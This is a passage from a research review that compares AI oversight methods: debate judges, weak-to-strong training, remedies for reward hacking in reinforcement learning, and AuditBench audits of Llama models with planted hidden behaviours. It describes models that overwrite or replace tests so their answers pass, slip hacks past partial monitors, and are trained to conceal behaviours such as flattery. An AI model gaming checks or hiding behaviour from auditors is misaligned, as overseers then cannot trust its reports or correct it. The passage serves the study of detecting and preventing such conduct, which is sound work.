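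The mechanism is plausible because the advisers nearly always reached agreement and a GPT-4o-mini judge accepted the agreed answer at least 99.5% of the time, which left a better judge little to add. In a debate the judge has to decide, so its ability matters. But leads of about three points on 367 questions could easily be chance. Because the judge accepts nearly every agreed answer, the protocol also relies on the advisers being honest, as Jiang and colleagues assume they are.

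In one control, the two advisers argued without seeing each other's arguments. Judges did surprisingly well, averaging 57.0%, well above their average under debate. On one set of questions, with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 advising, judges scored 57–58% in this control and no more than 45% under either interactive protocol. A study comparing only the two interactive protocols would have missed the best option for those questions.

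### Human judges and model judges

Most of these experiments depend on a weak model being a fair substitute for a person. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this with 507 people and several models as judges. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote all the arguments, which were about little-known scientific and technological developments. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it about the same (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Among the model judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered Gemma-3-4B's from 72.3% to 47.5%, no better than chance. Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate under both debate and consultancy, with no significant difference between the two methods.

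Whether debate beats no help therefore depends on who is judging. The changes were statistically significant for both the human judges and Gemma. But the humans had more room to improve than models that were already right 85% of the time, because Carro and colleagues balanced the human groups so that about half the people began with a mistaken general belief. Even so, a team that plans to use human judges should not rely on a ranking obtained with a small model as the judge.

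### When the verdict becomes the reward

The experiments so far measured how well a judge decides between fixed advisers, but an adviser in training can learn the judge's weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, using verdicts from the weaker Flash Lite as the reward. The judge saw only the solution in the baseline, while in debate it also saw an objection from a critic, who received a higher reward when the solution received a lower one.

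Debate reached a peak accuracy of 74.7%, against 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for training on the true answers. After its peak, the baseline's accuracy fell as the model learned to fool the judge, while debate's held steady. The size of debate's lead therefore depends on when training stops. A short run might favour the baseline, because debate learned more slowly.

A still weaker judge made the hacking start sooner, but adding a round in which the solver answered the critic compensated for this. Elasky and colleagues had found that removing such rebuttals made no difference to verdicts on fixed models. Both results can be right, because a fixed model has not been trained against the judge. Dropping the extra round to save money, based on a test of fixed models, might remove a safeguard that matters only during training.

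Debate also needed a word limit, because without one the critic wrote ever longer objections and won almost every time. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* discusses concurrent work by Wells and colleagues in which the critic did learn to exploit the judge. The model in that experiment had nearly mastered its easier problems before training began, so task difficulty may partly explain the different outcomes.

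### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Weak-to-strong training approaches the gap from the other side. Instead of helping the overseer judge better, it tries to make the strong model learn what the overseer meant and ignore the overseer's mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained small models on correct answers, had them label new examples, and trained larger models on those imperfect labels. They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

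$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong model trained on weak labels} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model trained on correct labels} - \text{weak model}}$$

If the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model scores 70% with weak labels and 80% with correct labels, the PGR is 0.5. The PGR becomes unstable when the gap is narrow. If the strong model would score only 64% with correct labels, an error of one percentage point in its score with weak labels moves the PGR by 0.25.

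Burns and colleagues tested models from the GPT-4 family on 22 language tasks, chess puzzles and reward modelling, which means predicting which ChatGPT replies people prefer. With no special remedy, larger students recovered more of the gap on language tasks but less on chess. On reward modelling, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

They found a different best remedy for each:

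- On language tasks, they rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where it disagreed with the labels. At the largest gap this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students it did slightly worse than no remedy, so the ranking reversed with the gap.
- On chess, bootstrapping helped: a small model supervised a slightly larger one, which supervised the next. In preliminary tests it helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling.
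- On reward modelling, they first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations, without the human ratings. This added roughly 10 to 20 points of PGR.

Bootstrapping helped in chess but not in reward modelling, so a team that had tested only chess would have recommended it to people who build reward models. EleutherAI, a research organisation, later tried several remedies, and only a version of the confidence method showed possible signs of consistent improvement.

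*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) varied the sizes of both models and found that its own method gained most when the two were close in size. The confidence method had gained most when they were far apart, so a comparison at a single size gap could easily favour either method. The weak model's training data matters too. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) found that strong students rarely used as much of their ability when the weak model had learned from a different kind of data.

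The strongest recent result comes from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for better training methods on a set of chat preferences. The agents reached a PGR of 0.97, compared with 0.23 for the best method tuned by people, but their methods did not all transfer to other settings. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and code. A second worked on mathematics but failed on code, because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much weaker there. Another of the top methods, tried on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, gained only 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

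### What a comparer should vary

Experiments on protocols with a judge should keep the advisers and questions fixed and vary three things. The first is the judge's strength. At least one judge should be close to the advisers in ability and one far below them, and the experiment should include human judges if people will do the job in practice. Experimenters should also measure a judge's ability to check answers separately from its ability to produce them. The second is access to information. The judge should decide both with and without any source the advisers can read, and both alone and with the advisers' help. The third is who picks the side an adviser argues, and experimenters should report accuracy separately for right and wrong advice. Experiments on weak-to-strong training should likewise vary the supervisor and the student separately.

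Debate may be the right protocol for one kind of gap between system and overseer without being the best overall. If nobody has time to read a million lines of code, it hardly matters that reading the source would beat a debate about it. But supporters of debate then have to specify which kind of gap they mean and provide evidence from that kind. Success in experiments where the judge can't see the article supports using debate when advisers can quote sources that the judge can verify, but it is much weaker support when the judge can see everything and still can't follow the reasoning. The gap will also widen if systems improve while their human overseers stay the same, so results at several gap sizes are more useful than a large lead at one.

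## Choosing the starting model

Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model does, so the model's habits before training are part of the starting conditions. In Wong and colleagues' coding environment, each training step samples 256 answers. A model that hacks 1% of the time gives GRPO two or three hacks to reinforce at every step. A model that hacks once in 100,000 answers produces about one hack in 390 steps, which is almost a whole run. Both models could have the same solve rate, so a team that measured only difficulty would expect them to respond to training the same way.

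*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of reward checkers that make mistakes. In one, Egashira and colleagues built checkers that wrongly accepted any answer containing a chosen trigger. The model ended at 85.6% accuracy with an accurate checker, 64.3% when the trigger was opening with "Certainly", and 0.6% when the trigger was the word "python". The damage depended on the product of how often the model used the trigger before training and the advantage the trigger brought.

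Researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning adds to a model's hacking habits. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) contrasts the view that models simply inherit their hacking from earlier training with the view that reinforcement learning amplifies small traces of it.

### A few hacks among the examples

*Countdown-Code*, which uses number puzzles with an editable test, provides evidence for both views. The researchers trained eight Qwen and Llama models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. With reinforcement learning alone, two learned to hack and six improved at the puzzles.

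Before the reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the six models on example solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, which sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution. They kept every example that passed the tests, as developers commonly do, so about 1.2% of the 15,599 examples were hacks.

| Starting model | Reinforcement learning alone | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
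| Qwen2.5 3B | hacks about 60% of the time | already hacking |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | hacks | already hacking |
| Qwen2.5 7B | no hacking | 96% in the final test |
| Qwen3 8B | no hacking | peaks at 80–90% |
| Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B | no hacking | below 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | no hacking | near zero |

Suppose a remedy halves hacking in any model but slightly lowers accuracy. On the fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B, it would cut hacking from 96% to 48% and easily beat doing nothing. On the same model without fine-tuning, or on Llama 3.1 8B, there would be no hacking to reduce, so the remedy would do worse than doing nothing because it lowers accuracy. On Llama 3.2 3B, it would reduce hacking by less than 10 percentage points, which a small experiment might miss. *Countdown-Code* compares its remedies only on the fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B, so its ranking of them may not apply to other starting models.

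The paper doesn't report repeated runs with different seeds. A model that stayed honest in one run might hack in another, since runs with identical starts had both outcomes on Wong and colleagues' easy problems.

The smaller models may have resisted learning to hack because their training data contained too few hacks. To test this, the researchers made data sets of 2,000 examples each, in which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks, and gave each model the same amount of training on every set. Llama 3.2 3B now reached a hacking rate of about 80% on all three sets, and it only got there sooner when the share of hacks was larger. With 5% hacks, Qwen2.5 3B levelled off at about 19% and Qwen2.5 Coder 3B at about 40%. With 10% or 20%, both reached roughly 45–52%.

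The set with 5% hacks contains only 100 hacks, versus about 187 in the original data, yet it made Llama 3.2 3B hack at least four times as often. The proportion of hacks therefore seems to matter more than their number, although the original data also contained many more honest examples. Honest examples may even protect a model. Qwen2.5 3B hacked about 60% of the time after reinforcement learning alone, but only 19% after fine-tuning on data that was 95% honest. That comparison is rough because one figure comes from a final test and the other from training.

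The starting point may also affect how a model hacks. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5 7B almost always replaced the test with one that accepts any answer, as o4-mini had done in some of its examples. Qwen2.5 3B, which learned to hack without examples, changed the puzzle's target number to one it could reach and never touched the test. Making the test file read-only would block nearly all of the 7B model's hacks but none of the 3B model's. *Countdown-Code* attributes the difference to the fine-tuning, but the models also differ in size, and the researchers updated all the weights of the 3B model but only a small added set for the 7B model.

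### Rewards that work on one model family

An unusual starting model can also make a worthless reward look useful. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on maths problems and varied only what earned the reward. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 problems.

| Reward | What earns it | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
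| Correct | giving the right answer | 29.1 points |
| Majority vote | giving the answer the model chose most often before training | 27.1 points |
| Incorrect | giving a particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| Random | winning a coin toss | 21.4 points |
| Format | putting any answer in the required box | 13.8 points |

A team that tried a new reward on this model could therefore see a 20-point gain even if the reward contained no information. The same spurious rewards had little effect on OLMo2 models, from the Allen Institute for AI, and Llama models mostly stayed flat or got worse. Shao and colleagues also tested two published methods, one that trains on a single example and one that trains on the model's own majority answers to the test questions. Both worked well on Qwen models but rarely helped the others.

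Part of the explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python. It did so in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28% of the rest. Training with any of the weak or spurious rewards raised the share of its answers containing code to around 90% or more. When the researchers made models begin their answers with a stated plan to use Python, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 15 points, but Llama 3.1 8B Instruct lost 21.6.

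This difference reversed the ranking of two rewards, the format reward and a version that rewarded the same format only if the answer contained no Python. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the plain format reward was better because its benefit disappeared when Python was forbidden. OLMo2-7B-SFT got worse with the plain format reward but gained 8.9 points when Python was forbidden. It had been writing Python in 98% of its answers, with 21% accuracy, compared with 40% when it used only words. Neither reward is an alignment technique, but the ranking of remedies for reward hacking could reverse in the same way if one of them discouraged a habit that helps one model and hurts another.

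### Why random rewards might help

Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to clipping, the part of GRPO that limits how far an update can raise a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a probability of 0.6 can rise to 0.72, but a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Random rewards might therefore strengthen whatever the model already does often, such as writing Python.

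Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, instead blame leaked test questions. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems, and Llama 3.1 8B for 3.8%. On a newer benchmark, neither model could do this at all. When Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on freshly generated arithmetic, only correct rewards brought steady improvement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that spurious rewards lead the model to retrieve memorized answers.

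Some of the gain may also come from an artificially low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat format sharply lowered the untrained model's accuracy, and that much of the apparent improvement from training only restored the score the model had without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticize several reinforcement learning papers on similar grounds, arguing that training should at least beat the improvement from better prompting alone.

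In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) reject both clipping and leaked questions as explanations for the gains from random rewards. In their runs, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved with clipping switched off. Random rewards also helped a Llama model that had learned from the outputs of a stronger reasoning model, but did not bring similar gains to the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model's strength on the training problems matters most, because random rewards reinforce fewer mistakes when most answers are right.

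Chen and colleagues' Llama result is good evidence that the effect is not peculiar to Qwen. It is weaker evidence against leaked questions as the cause, because they acknowledge signs that both the Llama model's base and its teacher were trained on MATH-500.

Gupta and Joshi regard the dispute as open. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, so many published results on faulty rewards may depend on that family's peculiarities. Researchers comparing techniques can guard against this by also training the same starting model with random rewards. If that run improves as much as the one using the technique, the technique's reward probably isn't the cause.

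### The same model at different checkpoints

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, which are copies of the model saved during training, to study how its response to reinforcement learning changes as it develops. Two checkpoints each solved 3.5% of a set of synthetic arithmetic problems. After the same training with correct rewards, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%. The solve rate before training is useful for measuring difficulty, but starting models with the same solve rate can't be treated as equivalent.

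Mao and colleagues also tested whether the better checkpoint gains more only because it generates better answers to learn from. They took one checkpoint from the end of general pretraining and another from shortly after the developers switched to more selective, task-focused data. They trained both on identical answers with identical random rewards, 16 times each. When the earlier checkpoint had written the answers, it gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. When the later checkpoint had written them, the earlier one gained 2.9 points and the later one 13.7. Since both learned from the same material, the difference must lie in the models. Leaked problems are also an unlikely explanation, because the problems were synthetic.

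Results varied widely between runs. The later checkpoint's best run rose from 13.5% to 80%, even though the average gain on that set of answers was only 4.5 points. A team that compared the best run of each technique could easily pick the wrong winner.

These experiments used correct or random rewards. Preference training, which learns from people's judgements of better and worse answers, depends on the starting model for a further reason. Two common methods are PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which generates new answers during training and usually scores them with a learned reward model, and DPO (direct preference optimisation), which usually learns from a fixed set of answer pairs. In theory both aim for the same compromise between earning reward and staying close to the starting model $\pi_0$:

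$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $r$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes moving away from the starting model. Suppose that bad answers score 1 point lower than good ones and $\beta$ is 0.5. Training then divides the odds of a bad answer by $e^2$, or about 7.4. A model that began with 40% bad answers ends with 8.3%, and a model that began with 1% ends with 0.14%. A comparison that started PPO from one checkpoint and DPO from another could therefore find a large gap between them even if both worked perfectly.

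Even when PPO and DPO start from the same checkpoint, the choice of checkpoint could affect which method wins. If the model rarely misbehaves, PPO seldom samples a bad answer to penalise, while DPO can learn from bad answers that another model wrote. If the model often misbehaves in its own way, PPO trains on those mistakes, while DPO's fixed pairs may not include them. DPO might therefore win in the first case and PPO in the second, but this reasoning doesn't show that such a reversal occurs. Mao and colleagues' checkpoints would suit a test of this because they respond differently to training but share an architecture and size.

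### AuditBench

Auditing techniques look for hidden behaviour in a finished model, so their starting model is the one being audited. How that model was trained can decide which technique looks best. To study this, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built the 56 target models in *AuditBench* from Llama 3.3 70B. They planted 14 behaviours across them, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, or writing code that only pretends to solve an impossible problem.

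They planted each behaviour by training some targets on transcripts of conversations that demonstrated it and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained targets of each kind to conceal the behaviour, some with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on answers that did not reveal it and others with KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation), a relative of DPO that learns from separate good and bad examples. The bad examples were confessions.

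KTO reduced confessions more than SFT whether the starting model had learned the behaviour from transcripts or documents, so in this case the starting model did not change the ranking of the two methods. However, KTO had the advantage of training on examples of confessions to avoid, which SFT lacked.

The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the target and, in 12 of the 13 set-ups, use an additional tool. After generating 25,000 tokens it made ten guesses, and succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran every set-up 16 times on every target.

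In the best tool overall, a second model wrote the openings of many different texts, and the target continued them as plain text, without the usual chat format. On targets that learned from documents and concealed their behaviour through SFT, this tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs, compared with 40.2% for chat alone, probably because continuing a document resembles the way these targets learned the behaviour. On targets that learned from transcripts and concealed it through KTO, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve did worse. A team that had only the easiest targets would have confidently recommended text completion, while one that had only the hardest might have told auditors to skip the tools.

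Five of the tools read or change the target's internal activations. For example, sparse autoencoders split the activations into features that people can interpret, and activation oracles describe the activations in words. The table compares the average success of these five tools with that of chat alone.

| How the target learned the behaviour | How it learned concealment | Internal tools compared with chat alone |
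|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | 46.9% against 40.2%, a gain of 6.7 points |
| Transcripts | SFT | within 1 point |
| Documents | KTO | a loss of 3.5 points |
| Transcripts | KTO | a loss of 3.8 points |

The ranking reverses, but the losses are small enough to be chance. Each kind of target had 224 runs with chat alone, which gives a standard error of about 3 points even if all the runs were independent. The gain of 6.7 points is about twice that. This is some evidence that the benefit of reading internals disappears on harder targets, and weaker evidence that reading them does harm. Sheshadri and colleagues also tuned their tools on 12 targets that had all learned concealment through SFT, so the tools might do better on KTO targets if tuned for them.

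The ranking of techniques reverses more clearly between targets with different planted behaviours. One set-up gave the investigator summaries from Petri, an automated program that tests models in many invented scenarios. In 41 of 64 runs with these summaries, the investigator discovered that the target deferred to mistaken users, compared with 17 runs with chat alone. But it discovered a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs with the summaries, compared with 60 with chat alone. Investigators with Petri's summaries asked the target fewer questions of their own and often pursued ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the planted behaviour.

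### Planted behaviour and behaviour that arises in training

An experimenter who plants a behaviour in a model knows what the right answer is. Without that knowledge, an auditor who finds nothing cannot tell whether the tool is poor or the model is harmless. Planting also lets experimenters test a tool on many behaviours and repeat each test, which is difficult with the rare cases that developers discover by accident.

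But planting may leave traces that ordinary training does not. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, interpretable part of a model, which could make its behaviour easier to find. Such training can also have side effects. In the first version of their KTO targets, some models learned to finish an answer and then invent the user's reply because of a mistake in the data. They found this in 20.3% of the transcripts they checked, corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. If they had missed it, the problem could have distorted the results for tools that make the target write a user's messages.

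Hacking in *Countdown-Code* arose more naturally. Nobody asked o4-mini to cheat, and the two models that hacked without fine-tuning discovered how to do it themselves. Such models are better for testing whether a remedy works on behaviour that nobody designed, but they give the experimenter less control. The behaviour may not appear in every run, and measuring it requires the true reward.

If planted behaviours are easier to find than those that developed gradually, an auditing tool that fails on planted behaviours is unlikely to do better on gradual ones, but a tool that succeeds may still fail on gradual ones. This argument doesn't apply to targets trained with KTO to hide what they do, since they may be harder to audit than models that were never trained to conceal anything.

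## Trying the same remedies for reward hacking in different environments

Researchers have tested the same few remedies for reward hacking in several environments and reached conflicting recommendations. Different papers favour penalising flagged answers, dropping them from training, or cleaning the data that the model learned from beforehand. The environment alone may not explain the conflict, because the studies also differ in their starting models, monitors, length of training and number of seeds.

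Wong and colleagues began in December 2025 with an early version of their coding environment, three seeds and 200 training steps. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, a 2026 workshop paper from the same team, added a medical environment and stressed how much results varied between runs. Their November 2026 paper covers coding, medical chat and biographies, with ten seeds each. *Countdown-Code* compares remedies on its number puzzles. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reuses those puzzles with a different model and a monitor that detects only one kind of hack.

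### How the remedies work

Penalty and screening both depend on a monitor's flags, but they treat a flagged answer differently. In the earlier group of sixteen answers, three pass honestly, one passes by hacking and twelve fail. The table gives the advantage of each kind of answer if the monitor flags only the hack and the penalty is 3 points.

| | Honest pass | Hack | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
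| No remedy | +1.73 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Penalty | +2.08 | −0.48 | −0.48 |
| Screening | +2.00 | 0 | −0.50 |

The penalty makes the hack less likely in future. Screening removes the hack before GRPO calculates the group's average, so training neither encourages nor discourages it.

If the monitor misses the hack and flags one of the honest passes, a penalty pushes that honest answer down to −0.48, while screening only discards it. Under either remedy, the missed hack gets a larger advantage than it would have had with no monitor. A penalty should therefore suppress hacking more strongly than screening when the monitor is right, but do more damage to honest work when it is wrong. Screening also makes the training batch smaller with every answer it drops.

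Developers can filter the fine-tuning data before reinforcement learning starts, removing example solutions that cheat so the model doesn't learn to cheat from them. In Countdown-Code, this requires an exact check of every example, but only once. Filtering can't help if the model discovers the hack by itself during reinforcement learning, as Qwen3-4B does in Wong and colleagues' coding environment.

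Inoculation prompting needs no monitor during training. Developers look for an instruction that makes the model misbehave, add it to the training prompts, and leave it out during testing and deployment. They hope the model will connect hacking with the instruction and behave honestly without it. One of the prompts in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) is a request to hack at every opportunity, on the grounds that this will help the developers understand their environments. Anthropic has used the technique in training Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026).

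Azarbal and colleagues proposed a variant called recontextualization in 2025. As Africa and Holmes describe it, the model writes its answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then trains on those answers under a prompt that permits it. Wong and colleagues' November paper, *Countdown-Code* and Ward and colleagues' paper did not include recontextualization in their comparisons, so it does not appear in the rankings that follow.

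### The verdicts side by side

| Remedy | Environment | Starting model | Seeds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Coding, December 2025 | Qwen3-4B | 3 | Best remedy; no run hacked with a probe as monitor |
| Screening | Coding, December 2025 | Qwen3-4B | 3 | Weaker; one run hacked with a probe, two with a judge |
| Inoculation prompting | Coding, December 2025 | Qwen3-4B | 3 | Incomplete protection, very variable |
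| Penalty | Coding, Wong and colleagues, November 2026 | Qwen3-4B | 10 | Most runs still hacked with an ordinary probe or judge |
| Screening | Coding, November 2026 | Qwen3-4B | 10 | Recommended for probes; no benefit with judges |
| Screening with a probe | Medical chat, November 2026 | Qwen3-4B | 10 | Better than a penalty |
| Screening with a probe | Biography, November 2026 | Qwen3-4B | 10 | Slightly worse than a penalty |
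| Penalty | *Countdown-Code* | Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned on data with 1.2% hacks | Not reported | Hacking below 20%, honest performance kept |
| Inoculation prompting | Countdown-Code | The same | Not reported | Hacking below 20%, honest performance only partly recovered |
| Clean fine-tuning data | Countdown-Code | Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned without the hacks | Not reported | Hacking near zero, best honest performance |
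| Penalty | Countdown-Code with a partial monitor, Ward and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on data with hacks | 3 | About 26% hacking |
| Inoculation prompting | The same | The same | 3 | Less hacking, but not none; ties with the best method if only half the prompts allow hacks |

### Penalty or screening in the coding environment

In the December 2025 results, penalties looked clearly better than screening. Across all the monitors the team tried, including simulated ones that made random mistakes, four screened runs ended with more than 20% hacking, compared with one penalised run. At equal monitor accuracy, screening had a small lead of about 2.3% in honest coding performance, which fits the arithmetic above.

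By November 2026 most runs with an ordinary penalty were hacking, and Wong and colleagues recommended using probes for screening. Luck could account for part of the change. Even if slightly more than half of penalised runs hack, three in a row will be clean about one time in eight. But the team had also extended training from 200 steps to 400, replaced a simple linear probe with a more elaborate one trained on unrelated examples of deceptive and flattering answers, and replaced Claude Haiku 4.5 with Qwen3 235B as the main judge.

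The two recommendations conflict more than the results do. Models can learn to adapt to a monitor that influences their training. Screening with probes prevented one form of this adaptation, which is the main reason for the November recommendation. Some screened runs hacked anyway, however. When Wong and colleagues pooled the probe and judge runs, fewer runs hacked when the monitor had more influence on the reward, and screening gives a monitor the least influence. A team that cares only about the hacking rate might therefore choose a penalty, while a team that also wants to rely on its probe after training has a good reason to screen.

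Screening can fail even with a perfect monitor. When Wong and colleagues used the true labels to screen out every hack, four of ten runs still learned to hack. They count an answer as a hack only if it overrides the test and its program is wrong. An answer that overrides the test but also solves the problem therefore stays in training and earns the full reward, so overriding becomes more common. A penalty on the true hacks would at least discourage overriding.

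In December, screening with true labels had left only 0.9% hacking. This is consistent with the later result. If four runs in ten eventually hack, there is about a one-in-five chance that none of three runs does, and the shorter training gave hacking less time to spread. The December team did notice hacking increasing slowly in some of the screened runs.

To find out why the conclusion about penalties changed, someone would have to test each remedy with each probe in the same version of the coding environment. Ten seeds for each of the four combinations would require 40 runs, each measured at 200 and 400 steps. That would take 320 to 480 GPU-hours, based on the 8 to 12 hours per run that Wong and colleagues report. The results would show whether the old probe also fails with longer training. If it doesn't, the change of probe is the more likely explanation.

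### The medical chat and the biographies

Outside coding, the November paper tested packages of changes. The package for probes combined screening, easier training problems and a lower threshold for flagging an answer. In the medical chat, it cut hacking by 22.4 percentage points compared with no monitor, but lowered performance by 1.2 points. In the biography task, where screening and the easier data both slightly hurt, it cut hacking by only 9 points.

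The two environments differ in more than the type of hack, so the results don't establish that screening suits flattery but not invented facts. In the medical chat, the temptation is a leading question in the prompt, which suggests a diagnosis that is wrong half the time. In the biography task, the prompt contains no temptation, and the loophole is that the reward counts detail twice. The medical runs lasted 400 steps and the biography runs 200. The medical probe was trained on flattering answers and the biography probe on hallucinations.

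The probes' error rates may matter most. Wong and colleagues checked each probe on sample answers at two thresholds and used the lower one in the improved package.

| | Hacks caught, higher threshold | Hacks caught, lower threshold | Honest answers flagged, higher threshold | Honest answers flagged, lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical chat | 18% | 75% | 10% | 48% |
| Biography | 62% | 68% | 27% | 32% |

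Lowering the threshold had a large effect on the medical probe but barely changed the biography probe. The medical probe then flagged nearly half of all honest answers. A penalty would have punished those answers, while screening only discarded them. Screening's advantage in the medical chat may therefore come from the probe's many false alarms and have little to do with medicine or flattery. Wong and colleagues did not test this explanation.

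The results with judges also suggest that success depends on the monitor. In the biography task, a naive judge did not reduce hacking, but a more capable judge with a lower threshold cut it by 86.2 points. Hallucination in this environment can therefore be reduced if the monitor can detect it.

Simulated monitors would distinguish between the two explanations. Wong and colleagues already built some for the coding environment by randomly flipping a share of the true labels. A team could give the medical chat and the biography task simulated monitors with identical error rates, then run penalty and screening in both with ten seeds. If the reversal disappeared, the probes would be the likely cause. Any reversal that remained would have to come from something else in the environments.

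The biography task also shows how much the choice of performance score matters. Its score adds up correctness, detail and quality and deducts for overly simple text, but has no separate deduction for hacking. Runs with no monitor scored 1.46, the best probe package 1.36 and the best judge package 1.25. The judge package hacked least and the runs with no monitor hacked most, so ranking by performance alone puts the most effective remedy last. Unmonitored models filled their biographies with detail, and although only 11% of their claims were correct, the detail raised their score by more than the errors lowered it.

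### How much the monitor can see

Penalties get their best result in *Countdown-Code*. The paper tests several remedies on a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B, which otherwise hacked 96% of the time. All of them brought hacking below 20%, but their effects on honest performance were very different. Instructions not to touch the tests reduced hacking quickly, but the strict version drove honest performance to zero and the milder one left it at about 40%. Inoculation prompting also lowered honest performance early in training, and the model only partly recovered. With penalties, honest performance kept improving. Clean fine-tuning data did best, with about 78% honest success at the end.

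Surprisingly light penalties had an effect in Countdown-Code, where a hack still earned between 25% and 75% of the full reward, depending on the version. In Wong and colleagues' coding environment, a penalty at half the usual weight did nothing. The difference probably arises because every hack in Countdown-Code involves changing a file in a forbidden way, which a simple file comparison can catch without error, and because the puzzles are easier for the model. If a hack earns half the reward, honest work earns more on average once the model solves more than half the puzzles, and this model could reach 78%. By contrast, Qwen3-4B was solving only about a third of the hard LeetCode problems when it started hacking.

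The effect of the penalties also carried over to other coding problems. As the penalty grew, the share of apparently successful solutions that cheated fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode.

Ward and colleagues replaced the perfect detector with a monitor that recognises only one kind of hack, swapping a test for one that always passes. Penalised models stopped using that hack, but about 26% of their answers contained other hacks. Developers who relied on the monitor would have seen no hacking and might have released the model as safe.

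GRAFT (gradient routing adapter fine-tuning), the paper's own method, did best in this set-up. It gives the model two sets of extra neurons. Ordinary answers train both sets, but flagged answers train only one, which the developers delete at the end. Flags don't change the reward, so the model gains nothing by avoiding them. After the deletion, the model hacked on 1.6% of prompts. In a version without loopholes, it solved 79.2% of puzzles, up from 60.2% before training.

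The result for penalties appears to reverse within one environment, but Ward and colleagues used a different model and monitor from *Countdown-Code*. Training both Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3-8B with each monitor, exact and partial, would show which change matters more. The partial monitor seems the more likely cause, because training cannot penalize an answer that the monitor never flags.

Ward and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose environments and monitors in which penalties lead to undetected hacking, and that they didn't measure how often this happens in practice. That is a reasonable way to study a known failure, but it means penalties were bound to do badly in the comparison. The experiment is good evidence that GRAFT can work where penalties fail, but it doesn't show much about which is better in a typical environment.

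Their smaller experiments show that GRAFT's performance also depends on details of the setup. They trained SmolLM2-135M, a very small model, in six toy environments. GRAFT had the least hacking of the methods they compared, but a penalty often did better on the task itself. In one environment, which asks for sums, they swapped which hacks the monitor could and couldn't detect. GRAFT's hacking rate rose to about 60%, although the same swap made little difference in two other environments. In a variant of a sorting task, the model could not easily distinguish the prompts that allowed a hack, so it tried to hack all of them. GRAFT could not overcome this, and the penalty did slightly better at sorting.

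Filtering depends just as much on what the monitor can detect. *Countdown-Code* removed every hack from its fine-tuning data. Ward and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on coding-agent transcripts, half of which contained hacks, and tested a filter that caught only a fifth of the hacks. About 44% of the remaining transcripts still contained hacks, and the resulting model hacked more than models trained with most other methods, including inoculation prompting. Each method was run with only one seed, but it would be surprising if a filter that missed so many hacks worked.

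### Inoculation prompting across environments

Results for inoculation prompting vary the most. In the December 2025 benchmark, some runs ended with little hacking and others with hacking almost all the time. The prompt that best prevented hacking also harmed coding performance the most. In *Countdown-Code*, inoculation nearly eliminated hacking at test time. Ward and colleagues found an effect between these extremes, even though they reported results for the strongest of several prompts.

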